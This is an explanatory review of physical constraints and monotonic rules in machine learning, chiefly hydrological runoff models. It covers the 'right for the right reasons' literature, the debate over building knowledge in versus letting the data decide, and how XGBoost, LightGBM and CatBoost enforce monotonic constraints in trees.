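# Physical constraints and monotonic rules in machine learning: when they make models right for the right reasons, and when they fail

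## How a model can be right for the wrong reasons

A machine learning model learns from past examples to predict one quantity from others, such as a river's flow from rainfall and temperature, or a patient's risk from age and medical history. What it learns need not agree with what people already know about rivers or patients. Physical constraints and monotonic rules are two ways to build that knowledge into the model. A physical constraint is a requirement taken from physics, for instance that water neither appears from nowhere nor vanishes. A monotonic rule fixes the direction of an effect, for instance that more rain never lowers the predicted flow. Modelers add them mostly in the hope that the model will stay accurate in places and conditions its data did not cover.

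A small experiment shows why anyone would bother. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, fitted two simple models of a catchment (the land that drains to one point on a river) to the same daily record of runoff. One model conserves water. The other sends 15% of the water it receives to a sink that never appears in its outputs. The usual score for streamflow is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecast that always gives the average flow:

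$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t - \text{predicted}_t)^2}{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t - \text{average})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The water-conserving model scored 0.97 and the leaky one 0.93. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good, so these scores would give a water manager no reason to distrust either model.

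This is partly because river flow varies so much from day to day that a steady error barely lowers the score. For example, if a river's flow has a standard deviation equal to its mean, a model that predicts exactly 15% too little flow every day still scores about 0.955. Fitting can also hide a leak, because a model that loses water in one place can compensate by evaporating too little in another.

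### Models, data and tests

A model takes quantities as inputs and produces a number, its prediction. The modeler fits the model on training data, a set of cases with known answers, by adjusting it until a measure of its error (the loss) is small. The modeler then scores it on test data, cases kept out of the fitting.

The value of the test depends on where those test cases come from. An in-distribution test draws them from the same places and conditions as the training data, such as other days from the same rivers, in the same climate. An out-of-distribution test uses places or conditions that the training data did not cover. The second kind is much closer to what people want from a flood model, because even long records cover only a small share of possible conditions. Li and colleagues describe a catchment by six quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, and divide each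 into ten levels, which gives a million possible combinations. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5% of those combinations.

Gradient-boosted trees are one of two model families that come up repeatedly in work on constraints. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (was yesterday's rain above 20 mm?) and gives a fixed number as the prediction at the end of each path. A single small tree is crude, so gradient boosting adds up many of them. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree fits the errors that remain, for hundreds of rounds. As an input increases, the combined prediction stays flat between sudden jumps, and it remains flat beyond the largest training value.

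A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Because the resulting function is smooth, or nearly so, we can compute its input gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change for a tiny change in any one input.

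Both families are flexible enough to fit the same data in many ways, and the training loss does not measure whether a fit reflects the real process or just happens to work.

### Hard, soft and monotonic constraints

A constraint narrows that choice. A soft constraint is a penalty added to the training loss. A modeler who wants water to balance can add a term that grows with the imbalance. Training then trades the imbalance off against the ordinary error, so violations are still possible. A hard constraint holds for every input because of how the model is built. If a network is built to divide each millimeter of rain among evaporation, runoff and storage in shares that sum to one, it conserves water whatever its weights.

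A monotonic constraint has a precise definition. Let $f$ be the model, let $x_j$ be the chosen input, and let $x_{-j}$ stand for all the others. The model is increasing in input $j$ if

$$f(a, x_{-j}) \le f(b, x_{-j}) \quad \text{whenever } a \le b, \text{ for every value of } x_{-j}.$$

A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality. For a smooth model, an increasing constraint means that the gradient with respect to the input is never negative. A prediction that stays constant as the input rises also satisfies this constraint, which only requires that the prediction never fall.

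Because $x_{-j}$ appears on both sides, the rule compares two cases that are identical except in one input. It does not determine how the prediction and that input move together across a dataset, where the trend can be the opposite of the one in the rule. Here are six invented storms, three over rocky ground and three over sand.

| Ground | Rain (mm) | Runoff (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20 | 14 |
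| Rock | 30 | 22 |
| Rock | 40 | 30 |
| Sand | 60 | 6 |
| Sand | 70 | 9 |
| Sand | 80 | 12 |

Each extra millimeter of rain adds 0.8 mm of runoff on rock and 0.3 mm on sand. But a straight line fitted to all six points shows runoff falling by 0.2 mm for each extra millimeter of rain, because the heavy storms happened to fall on sand, which absorbs more of the rain. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Someone who looked only at the overall trend would impose a rule that runoff decreases with rain, the opposite of what happens on either surface.

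The table also shows that whether a model can obey a correct rule and still be accurate depends on its other inputs. A model given both columns can obey an increasing rule and fit all six storms exactly. With rain alone, the best fit by squared error that never decreases as rain increases is nearly useless. It predicts 14 mm for the smallest storm and 15.8 mm for all the rest. The rule is still true of the world, but the model lacks the other input it needs to fit the storms while obeying it.

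Such reversals occur in real data and can be dangerous. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients that learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthmatic patients did have lower risk in the records, because hospitals gave them better care from the start. With equal care, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because it made the predictions more accurate. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have denied asthmatic patients the early care that made those predictions accurate.

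### The idea in hydrology

Hydrologists worried about models being right for the wrong reasons long before neural networks were common. In *Empirical and Causal Models in Hydrology*, Klemeš (1982) listed ten reasons why hydrologic models work or seem to work, most of them unflattering. One is that nobody publicizes the models that fail. Another is "Model Works for the Wrong Reasons". His example is Ptolemy's system of the planets, which put the Earth at the center and still predicted common astronomical events with reasonable accuracy. Klemeš saw the same problem in models with many fitted parameters, where physically unrealistic values of some parameters can make up for wrong assumptions elsewhere. The same kind of compensation occurs in the leaky catchment example, which came more than forty years later.

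In one study, simple seasonal averages of past flows predicted a river's flow better than an elaborate model of the catchment. Klemeš accepted the result but denied that it settled anything, because conditions in the basin were essentially the same in the fitting and test periods. If a city replaced the farmland, the averages could not account for the change, while the elaborate model could at least represent it, even if badly. He thought models should be judged by their credibility in unknown conditions, which accuracy in known conditions does not measure.

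Four years later, Klemeš (1986) turned this into a testing procedure in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*. He proposed four tests, with harder tests for models meant for harder tasks. In the first, the modeler fits the model on one period and tests it on another. In the second, the modeler tests it on a neighboring catchment. The third, the differential split-sample test, uses two periods chosen to differ, for example by fitting on wet years and testing on dry ones. The fourth changes both place and climate. Klemeš claimed no originality for the tests and considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

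The third rung, the differential test, separates models that score similarly on the first. Behfar, Booij and Nourani ran two conceptual models (simplified catchments made of linked water stores), an older AI model and a deep learning model through both the ordinary and the differential test. Both kinds of model captured the response to rainfall, but the conceptual models did better once the conditions differed. However, a model can perform well in a dry decade because its errors happen to cancel, so a better score under new conditions does not show why a model succeeded.

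Hydrologists now describe that gap as getting the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by the hydrologist James Kirchner for this problem. They also connect it with equifinality, the finding that models with quite different internal water budgets can get the same score.

### The idea in machine learning

Ross and colleagues popularized the phrase "right for the right reasons" in machine learning. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalize well and agree with what experts know. They added a way to train models for the second property.

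Suppose an expert can mark, for some training examples, which inputs ought to be irrelevant. Write $A_{nd} = 1$ if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The loss then has three parts:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class $k$ of example $n$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class. The second part takes the input gradient, keeps only the entries the expert marked, and squares them, so training pushes the model to stop responding to those inputs. The third part keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

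Ross and colleagues deliberately made this constraint soft. They argued that experts' markings are imprecise, so deleting the marked inputs or forbidding their use outright would take the markings too literally.

In their clearest experiment, they planted a false cue in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Without the cue, their network got 96% of the test images right. They then put a small gray square in a random corner of every image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Trained on these images, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the plain images.

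The network that relied on the planted squares scored higher in training (99.6%) than the one trained with the penalty (98%), and a held-out set with the same squares would not have revealed the problem. The usual way to choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ is to pick the value that scores best on held-out data. If those data share the false cue, this procedure will tend to select no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommended raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal in size, which requires no clean data but is only a rule of thumb.

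The experiment is also a friendly one. The experimenters knew where the false cue was because they had put it there.

Later work has pursued the same aim but found problems with the gradient penalty. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested the penalty on a harder version of the digit task, in which the decoy and the digit swap places at random. The penalty reduced the model's response to the decoy but also to the digit, probably because it smoothed the whole function. Combining the penalty with training that makes predictions robust to changes in the irrelevant inputs worked better than either method alone.

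In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) traced the problem to the gradient of strongly nonlinear networks, which can be close to zero at a training example but large a tiny distance away. The original penalty applies only at the example itself, so a network can satisfy it and still rely on the cue. In practice the penalty works only if all the weights are shrunk heavily, which also hampers learning from the inputs that matter. Their alternative penalizes the largest gradient in a small neighborhood of each example. It cut test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods, and marking a fifth of the training examples was enough.

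Other methods built on this idea change what the penalty acts on or what it is used for. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) applies a gradient penalty to features the network has learned instead of to the raw inputs, which suits cases where no single pixel or column carries the false cue. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports the largest gains when training data are scarce, unbalanced or contaminated by misleading cues. *GridVQA-X* (2026) uses this kind of supervision to produce one model that relies on the true geometry of an image and another that exploits planted statistical shortcuts, so that researchers can test whether explanation methods reveal the difference.

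A monotonic rule also constrains the gradient, but where the 2017 penalty pushes it toward zero in the marked inputs, a monotonic rule prevents it from having the wrong sign. Ross and colleagues listed this signed version among the extensions worth trying. A hard monotonic constraint also avoids the weakness that Ghitu and colleagues found, because it holds for every possible input, including those between the training examples. It is a weaker requirement, however, because it fixes only the direction of one response, not its size.

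### Right reasons as right responses

Ross and colleagues' definition depends on the rules a model has learned, which are hard to identify in a large network. Li and colleagues examine something easier to check, which is how the model responds when one input changes and everything else stays the same. Their approach suggests a working definition in which a model has the right reasons for a given input if changing that input alone moves the prediction in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that established knowledge allows. This must hold across the conditions in which people intend to use the model, including those missing from its training data.

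The size of a model's response matters as much as its direction. A model that ignores rainfall never predicts less flow for more rain, so it satisfies the monotonic rule without having learned anything about rain. Li and colleagues therefore include bounds on size in many of their tests, and few of the models they ran passed the tests in full. One test requires that, under the same rain, air 3 °C warmer lowers runoff by at least a tenth of the increase in evaporative demand. Another requires that a 60 mm storm produces more runoff on a wet catchment than on a dry one, by at least 2% of the storm's rainfall.

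In the leaky catchment model, more rain still gives more runoff, so the model would satisfy a monotonic rule. But if rainfall increases by 100 mm and nothing else changes, evaporation, runoff and storage together account for only 85 mm of the added water.

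## Three views: build knowledge in, let the data decide, or test afterwards

Researchers who agree that a model should respond correctly to its inputs still disagree about how to make it do so. Some want to build existing knowledge into the model before training it. Others distrust much of that knowledge and would rather give a flexible model more data. Still others care less about how a model was built and want to test it after training.

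### Build knowledge in

*Theory-guided Data Science* (Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues, 2016) made the general case for combining scientific theory with machine learning. Its main example of failure is Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated flu-related doctor visits in the United States from search queries. The model did well at first but later predicted more than twice as many visits as occurred, partly because its first few years of data did not represent later years. Karpatne and colleagues think scientific problems are especially prone to this kind of failure because they involve many variables, few labeled examples and patterns that change over time, so a false relationship can look good even on held-out data.

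Their remedy starts from bias and variance. When the same kind of model is fitted to many different samples of data, bias is the gap between the average of those fits and the truth, and variance is how much the fits differ from one another. A very flexible model has low bias but high variance. The usual fix is a simpler model, which lowers the variance but raises the bias. Karpatne and colleagues argue that if modelers instead use scientific knowledge to discard only the candidates that break known laws, the variance falls and the bias probably does not rise, because the truth is not among the discarded candidates.

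For monotonic rules we can make this argument precise. Let $f^*$ be the best possible prediction from the available inputs, $\hat f$ the fitted model, and $C$ the set of functions that obey the rule. Any average of two increasing functions is also increasing, so $C$ is convex. If $f^*$ lies in $C$, then replacing $\hat f$ with the closest function in $C$, written $P_C \hat f$, never increases the distance to $f^*$:

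$$\|P_C \hat f - f^*\| \le \|\hat f - f^*\|$$

The double bars denote the root-mean-square difference over the inputs. The guarantee holds only if $f^*$ obeys the rule. For the six storms on rock and sand, the best prediction from rain alone breaks a true rule, so the guarantee does not apply. Training a model under a constraint is also not quite the same as correcting a finished one.

Another argument for building knowledge in is that data are often thinnest where predictions matter most. Record floods are rare, and Li and colleagues warn that a fitted model's predictions can level off above the largest flow in its training data. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, describes a similar problem in earthquake engineering. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of the ground toward a riverbank or other open edge when shaking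 liquefies wet soil. An earlier model of it was about 84% accurate overall, but in some regions with little data it predicted less risk for stronger shaking.

In *Deep learning and process understanding for data-driven Earth system science* (2019), Reichstein, Camps-Valls and colleagues go further and propose hybrid models, in which a neural network supplies parameters or corrections to physical equations. For example, the equations for the diffusion of water through plants are well established, but scientists know much less about how plants regulate that flow. A hybrid would keep the equations and learn the regulation from data. In hydrology, the differentiable models of Feng and colleagues already do something similar. According to Li and colleagues, these models place a process-based core inside a trainable system, so the stores and flows of water remain explicit.

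Reichstein and colleagues also expect physical consistency to make models more credible. If a hard constraint prevents a model from predicting less flow for more rain, an outside auditor can confirm this from the model's structure, without relying on the modeler's word or testing every possible storm.

How much this helps may depend on the amount of data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, advise physicists to build in structure when they cannot get accuracy from scale. They also cite experiments on building in a symmetry, such as the rule that rotating the input should not change the answer. Doing so greatly lowered the error at a given scale, but the error fell slightly more slowly as the scale grew. Suppose the error with $n$ training examples is $10/n^{0.5}$ for an unconstrained model and $4/n^{0.45}$ for a constrained one. With these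 invented numbers, the constrained model has the lower error up to about 91 million examples and the higher error beyond that.

### Let the data decide

In *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?*, Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) argue that hydrologists have too much faith in their theories. Traditional models lose accuracy when hydrologists move them from one catchment to another. The common explanations were that every catchment is unique and that the data are inadequate. Nearing and colleagues think deep learning has refuted both. Their evidence comes from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for time series that carries a memory of past inputs. In catchments whose flow records it had never seen, the LSTM predicted flow better on average than traditional models fitted to those records. So catchments do share patterns that a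 model can learn from existing data.

LSTMs transfer better than traditional hydrological models despite having several orders of magnitude more adjustable parameters, although hydrologists also used to blame poor transfer on having too many. Nearing and colleagues therefore blame the equations, and write that the structure in traditional models "actively hurts us". In terms of bias and variance, the equations ruled out correct relationships along with wrong ones. An editorial, *Broadening the use of machine learning in hydrology* (2021), likewise credits the field's progress to training on large amounts of data rather than to process-based assumptions.

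This argument is strong against particular equations, such as a formula for how fast soil drains, but much weaker against conservation of mass or a single monotonic rule, which rule out far fewer functions.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues argue in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* that a constraint can only remove functions from the very wide range a neural network can already represent. It is therefore useful only if it helps training find a better function among those that remain. This is compatible with the position of Karpatne and colleagues. When data are scarce, many functions fit them equally well and it helps to remove the bad ones, but plentiful and varied data may have ruled those out already.

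Frame and colleagues became skeptics after a test in which conservation of mass worsened predictions for storms larger than any in the training data. They had expected it to help, because an ordinary LSTM can lose the excess water, while a conserving one has to store or release it.

*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, examines another reason for doubt, measurement error. Suppose that 1,000 mm of rain and snow falls on a mountain catchment each year. The gauges record only 800 mm, because wind carries snow past them, and 850 mm leaves as streamflow. Although the catchment does conserve mass, a model that enforces conservation on the recorded 800 mm will predict at least 50 mm too little flow each year. An unconstrained model can learn to make up the difference.

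Nearing and colleagues speculate that forecasters might one day predict floods directly from the winds, pressures and temperatures in a climate model, without any hydrological model. More modestly, they want hydrologists to put pieces of theory into neural networks and measure whether each piece improves on a network that learns from data alone.

### Test the finished model

Li et al. and Kumar both start from the fact that a hard constraint guarantees only what its builder thought to include. A network that conserves water, for example, can still respond wrongly to warmer air. In Kumar's case, engineers do not want a model to predict lateral spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep. A monotonic rule can make the predicted risk fall as groundwater gets deeper, but it cannot ensure that the risk falls far enough, because strong shaking and a nearby riverbank could still keep it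 high.

Li and colleagues treat the model as a black box. Their software generates artificial weather and runs the model on it in a sealed container that the test code cannot access. Before accepting a test, the team checks that reference models that obey the physics exactly pass it and that deliberately flawed models fail. One flawed model sets its water storage to whatever makes the budget balance. It would pass a check of the balance alone, but a separate check detects that its storage drifts outside the physical range.

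Kumar uses formal verification, which checks every input in a stated range, not just a sample. This is possible because gradient-boosted trees divide the inputs into a finite number of regions and make one fixed prediction in each. A program called a solver either finds an input that breaks a rule or proves that none exists. Kumar also tried sampling a grid of 1.6 billion inputs, but this missed a violation that the solver found in 0.19 seconds.

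Kumar would first train the model for accuracy, then verify it, use the violations to decide which constraints to add, retrain and verify again. Kumar argues that constraining the model thoroughly at the start can't replace verification, because the available constraints for trees act on one input at a time and so cannot express a rule such as "far from a riverbank and weak shaking means low risk".

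Testing a model afterwards depends on expert knowledge as much as building that knowledge in does. If the experts get the direction of an effect wrong, a test will reject a correct model, just as a constraint would spoil one. Kumar set the thresholds for one earthquake, in Christchurch in 2011, and warns that engineers elsewhere would have to recalibrate them. Kumar also points out that proving something about a model doesn't show that its predictions are accurate.

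Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, because their tests mostly use an invented catchment, they cannot always tell whether a model trained on real rivers fails because it violates physics in general or just because the inputs are unlike any in its training data. But either would be a reason to worry for someone who wants to use the model in new conditions.

### Common ground

These positions overlap a good deal. Karpatne and colleagues concede that theory-based models predict underground flow poorly. Reichstein and colleagues note that complex physical models can also fail badly outside the conditions they were made for, and recommend testing machine learning models on data from physical simulations. Nearing and colleagues found that the LSTM did better on average but not in every catchment, and take this as a sign that some theory might still help. They suggest trying, among other things,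 penalties for breaking conservation or monotonicity. Li and colleagues describe building physics in and testing for it afterwards as complementary.

Some researchers also appear on more than one side. The hydrologist Hoshin Gupta co-wrote both Nearing and colleagues' commentary and *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which builds hydrological processes into a water-conserving network.

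The three views differ mostly on the burden of proof. People who build knowledge in will include a well-established law unless it does visible harm. Nearing and colleagues would leave it out until someone shows that it improves predictions. Li and colleagues, like Kumar, will accept either design but want evidence about how the finished model behaves.

### Five disputed questions

The evidence could favor different views on different questions. One question is how far a model's test score falls when the modeler adds a constraint and changes nothing else. If the rule is true, advocates of building knowledge in expect almost no loss, or even a gain when data are scarce. A large loss from a true rule, in a model with good inputs and accurate measurements, would support letting the data decide. Kumar's approach would look best if a few targeted repairs lowered the score less than constraining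 everything from the start. But the change in score means little if the test data share the training data's false cues, such as the gray squares in the digit images.

People also disagree about where correct constraints come from. Farmani and colleagues found that adding vertical drainage (water seeping down through the soil) helped in dry and snowy catchments but hurt in rainy ones. If experts could state rules in advance that held from site to site, that would be a reason to build knowledge in. If their rules were often wrong, or had to be changed for each new site, that would be a reason to let the data decide. The case for testing afterwards would be stronger if tests caught wrong rules before anyone relied on them, and weaker if they repeated the experts' mistakes.

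If constraints help in new places, a constrained model's advantage over the same model without the constraint should grow with distance from the training sites. That advantage should shrink or vanish once the training data covers enough different catchments, if Nearing and colleagues are right. Advocates of testing need to show that the violations they find in advance predict where a model will later fail.

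Performance under new conditions is a separate question, because training on varied places only partly prepares a model for them. Frame and colleagues cite work in which an LSTM adapted to a catchment that had become wetter by using what it had learned from catchments with a similar climate. That cannot work for a climate that no catchment has had yet. If unconstrained models keep their lead on extremes and climates outside their training data, the main reason for building knowledge in disappears. If they fail there and constrained models don't, letting the data decide is dangerous when people most need a forecast. The tests of Li and colleagues would be useful if they could show in advance which models will remain reliable.

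The last dispute is over whether obeying a rule shows that a model has the right reasons. If models with one built-in law also tended to respond correctly in ways that nobody had built in, that would be good evidence for building knowledge in. Letting the data decide would gain support if unconstrained models learned the right responses by themselves. Nearing and colleagues point to an LSTM whose internal memory tracked snow cover, although its training data contained only rain and snowfall, temperature and streamflow. If neither happens reliably, modelers will have to test each response separately. But they have little practical reason to run such tests if models that pass do no better in new places and conditions than models that fail.

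## How monotonic rules work inside gradient-boosted trees

A gradient-boosted model can contain hundreds of trees and thousands of splits, too many for anyone to check by hand that more rain never lowers the predicted flow. Software libraries therefore enforce the rule while they build each tree. XGBoost, one of the most widely used libraries, rejects any split that would predict lower flow on the side with more rain, and it limits the values that later splits can produce.

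### How XGBoost chooses a split

*XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the ordinary method. Before adding a tree, XGBoost computes the first derivative $g_i$ and second derivative $h_i$ of the loss with respect to the current prediction for each training example $i$. If the loss is half the squared error, $g_i$ is the prediction minus the true value and $h_i$ is 1.

Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over the examples in one leaf (the end of a path through the tree). For squared error, $-G$ is then the total error that remains to be corrected and $H$ is the number of examples. Adding a value $w$ to the predictions in that leaf changes the loss by about $Gw + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)w^2$, where $\lambda$ is a setting that keeps leaf values small. The best value is

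$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ and squared error, this is just the average remaining error. Putting $w^*$ back into the loss shows how much a leaf with its best value reduces it:

$$S(G, H) = \frac{G^2}{2(H+\lambda)}$$

A split is worth making if two leaves with their own best values reduce the loss by more than one leaf would. The difference is the gain:

$$\text{Gain} = S(G_L, H_L) + S(G_R, H_R) - S(G_L+G_R,\, H_L+H_R) - \gamma$$

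The subscripts stand for the left and right sides, and $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. In the exact version of the algorithm, XGBoost sorts the examples by each input in turn, computes the gain at every possible threshold, and picks the split with the largest gain.

Suppose a leaf holds eight days, four with less than 20 mm of rain and four with more. The current model underpredicts runoff by a total of 1 mm over the four light days and 3 mm over the four heavy ones. With $\lambda = 1$, splitting the leaf at 20 mm gives the light days a leaf value of 1/5 = 0.2 and the heavy days 3/5 = 0.6. The gain is about 0.11 before subtracting $\gamma$.

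If the errors were reversed, the light days would get 0.6 and the heavy days 0.2, but the gain would be the same. The formula adds up the two sides regardless of which is larger, so it can't favor a split that agrees with a monotonic rule.

### The order check and the midpoint

Under a rule that runoff rises with rain, XGBoost checks the order of the two predictions separately from the gain. It accepts a split that predicts 0.2 for light rain and 0.6 for heavy rain, but if the values are reversed, it rejects the split, however large the gain, and looks for another.

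This check isn't enough, because either side may split again. Suppose the next split divides the light days by type of ground, and the two light days on rock get a value of 0.7. A light storm on rock now gets a larger correction than a heavy one, which still gets 0.6. The first split was in the right order and the second didn't involve rain, but together they break the rule.

XGBoost prevents this with the midpoint of the two leaf values, here 0.4. Its constraint code, in *split_evaluator.h*, stores the midpoint as an upper bound for every later leaf on the branch with less rain and a lower bound for every later leaf on the branch with more. If a leaf's best value lies outside its bounds, XGBoost uses the nearest bound, so the light days on rock get 0.4 instead of 0.7.

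Both branches inherit any bounds from higher up, even when the split is on an unconstrained input. Further splits on rain tighten these bounds. If the heavy branch splits again at 50 mm into leaves of 0.5 and 0.9, the new midpoint is 0.7, and leaf values for days with 20 to 50 mm must stay between 0.4 and 0.7. For a falling rule, the code swaps the upper and lower bounds.

Two days that differ only in rain follow the same path through the finished tree until a split on rain separates them, if one ever does. At that split, every leaf on the drier day's side is at or below the midpoint, and every leaf on the wetter day's side is at or above it, so the wetter day can't get the lower prediction. This holds for every such pair of days, so the tree obeys the rule as a hard constraint.

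The full model is a sum of such trees, each multiplied by a small positive number $\eta$, the learning rate. If every tree $f_k$ is increasing in rain, then for any rainfall amounts $a \le b$ and any fixed values $z$ of the other inputs,

$$\sum_k \eta f_k(a, z) \le \sum_k \eta f_k(b, z)$$

because each term on the left is no larger than the matching term on the right. If the model predicts a probability, it passes the sum through an increasing function, which preserves the order.

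Enforcing the rule on each tree is stricter than enforcing it only on their sum. In an ordinary boosted model, a later tree can correct an earlier one that overshot. But if no tree's output may fall as rainfall increases, and an early tree makes the jump between 10 mm and 30 mm of rain too large, no later tree can shrink it, because that would take a downward step. A small learning rate makes such overshoots less likely, since each tree adds only a fraction of its correction.

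XGBoost handles wrongly ordered splits differently in trees that predict several quantities at once. A split may put one quantity in the right order and another in the wrong order, so rejecting it would also lose the useful part. According to XGBoost's guide, *Monotonic Constraints*, version 3.4.0 gives both sides of the split the same value for any quantity in the wrong order. In the reversed example, both groups of days would get $(3+1)/(4+4+2) = 0.4$, subject to any bounds they inherit.

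### Looser bounds in LightGBM and other libraries

The midpoint lets each branch grow without checking the other, but it also forbids values that the rule allows. With the heavy days at 0.6, the light days on rock could be at 0.5 and still obey the rule, but the bound limits them to 0.4.

Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, proposed two less restrictive methods for LightGBM, another popular library, which used the midpoint at the time. Their faster method bounds each side by the actual value on the other side, 0.6 instead of 0.4 for the light days. That value can change when the other side splits again, so after each split the software climbs back up the tree, checks the opposite branch at every split on a constrained input, and updates the bounds there if necessary. Each leaf needs only one upper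 and one lower bound.

Their slower method allows different bounds for different parts of the same leaf, because a monotonic constraint compares only cases that differ in the constrained input alone. The prediction for a light storm on sand must not exceed the prediction for a heavy storm on sand, but the constraint doesn't compare it with the prediction for a heavy storm on rock.

One example uses points on a plane, where the prediction must rise from left to right. The first split gives predictions of 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The second divides the right half, giving 0.5 at the top and 0.8 at the bottom. Some points at the bottom left have a true value of 0.7, and the next split gives them their own leaf.

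| Method | Upper bound for the bottom-left points | Value they get |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Faster method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slower method | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The midpoint method sets the limit at 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6. The faster method sets it at 0.5, the lowest value anywhere on the right. Only the slower method compares these points with just the 0.8 region, which is level with them, and leaves out the 0.5 region above it.

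Auguste and colleagues also noticed that a split on a constrained input near the top of a tree puts bounds on every leaf below it, but the gain formula ignores how those bounds limit later splits. They added a penalty that multiplies the gain of splits on constrained inputs by a depth-dependent factor. For a setting $s$ above 1, the factor at depth $d$, counting the top of the tree as 0, is $1 - 2^{s-1-d}$, or zero where $s \ge d+1$. With $s = 2$, the penalty rules out these splits on the first two levels, halves their gain on the third and cuts it by a quarter on the fourth.

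Auguste and colleagues measured a small benefit when they tested the methods on Adult, a public set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They required the prediction to rise with age, years of education and weekly working hours. Compared with the midpoint method, their best combination reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training but only by about 0.1% around its best point. After many rounds, some test scores fell slightly below the midpoint method's, which they attributed to overfitting.

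The advantage plausibly shrinks because later trees can supply much of what one over-constrained tree misses. Auguste and colleagues expect larger gains from larger trees, where a bound near the top affects more leaves, but this experiment used only one dataset and one tree size (at most five levels deep), which isn't enough to confirm that. They also split the records between training and testing at random, so the experiment tested only in-distribution performance.

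Auguste and colleagues recommended replacing the midpoint method, but according to LightGBM's *Parameters*, it is still the default, under the name "basic". LightGBM also offers the faster alternative as "intermediate" and the slower one as "advanced". In the worst cases they described, the slower method could take up to twice as long, while the faster one added little time. The depth penalty is also available but off by default. LightGBM's developers expect each looser method to improve results significantly, which is more than the 0.1% gain on Adult would suggest.

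CatBoost, a third library, grows trees of a different shape. According to CatBoost's *Common parameters*, its default trees are symmetric, with every leaf on a level splitting on the same condition. A tree that splits on rain at one level and ground at the other has four leaves, so a rising rule on rain requires only two comparisons, light against heavy rain on rock and light against heavy rain on sand. The drawback is that a split on rain applies to every type of ground, even if it's useful on only one. CatBoost accepts monotonic rules only for numerical inputs and only when training on ordinary processors, not graphics cards. LightGBM doesn't accept them for categorical inputs either.

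### What the rule changes in the learned function

Where the data agree with the rule, a constrained model can look much like an unconstrained one. Where they disagree, it goes flat. XGBoost's guide shows this with artificial data in which the response to the first input is

$$5x_1 + \sin(10\pi x_1), \quad 0 \le x_1 \le 1$$

This curve rises by 5 overall, but in five waves, and it falls over about 45% of the range. An unconstrained model reproduces the waves, but a constrained model can't follow the falls, and it can't rise to the top of a wave without overestimating the trough that follows. The non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error is a staircase with five flat steps, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which cover about 86% of the range.

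scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints*, a tutorial for another library, uses the same formula, and its developers describe the constrained model as properly following the general trend instead of local variations. But those variations are real in this case, because the formula contains them and the random noise is tiny. The example is a good picture of how a constraint changes a curve and a poor argument for using one. If the waves were noise, flattening them would help.

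The same flattening happens with real records. YDF's *Monotonic*, a tutorial for Google's tree library, uses the Adult dataset with rules that prevent the predicted chance of a high income from falling as age or working hours increase. The prediction falls after age 60 without these rules, but can only level off or keep rising when they are applied.

A rule also removes splits that the tree could otherwise use. Suppose the model starts by predicting the average runoff, 15.5 mm, for all six of the earlier storms on rock and sand. If rain is the only input, there are five possible thresholds. Four put the higher average runoff on the side with less rain, so a rising rule rejects them. With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ both zero, the remaining split, between 20 mm and 30 mm, has a gain of 1.35, while the best rejected split, between 40 mm and 60 mm, has a gain of 126.75.

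To save time on large datasets, XGBoost can group an input's values into histogram bins and consider only thresholds between bins. If the 20 mm and 30 mm storms fell into the same bin, the tree would lose its last permitted threshold and would not split at all. XGBoost's developers warn that constraints can produce unnecessarily shallow trees in this way, and suggest increasing the number of bins.

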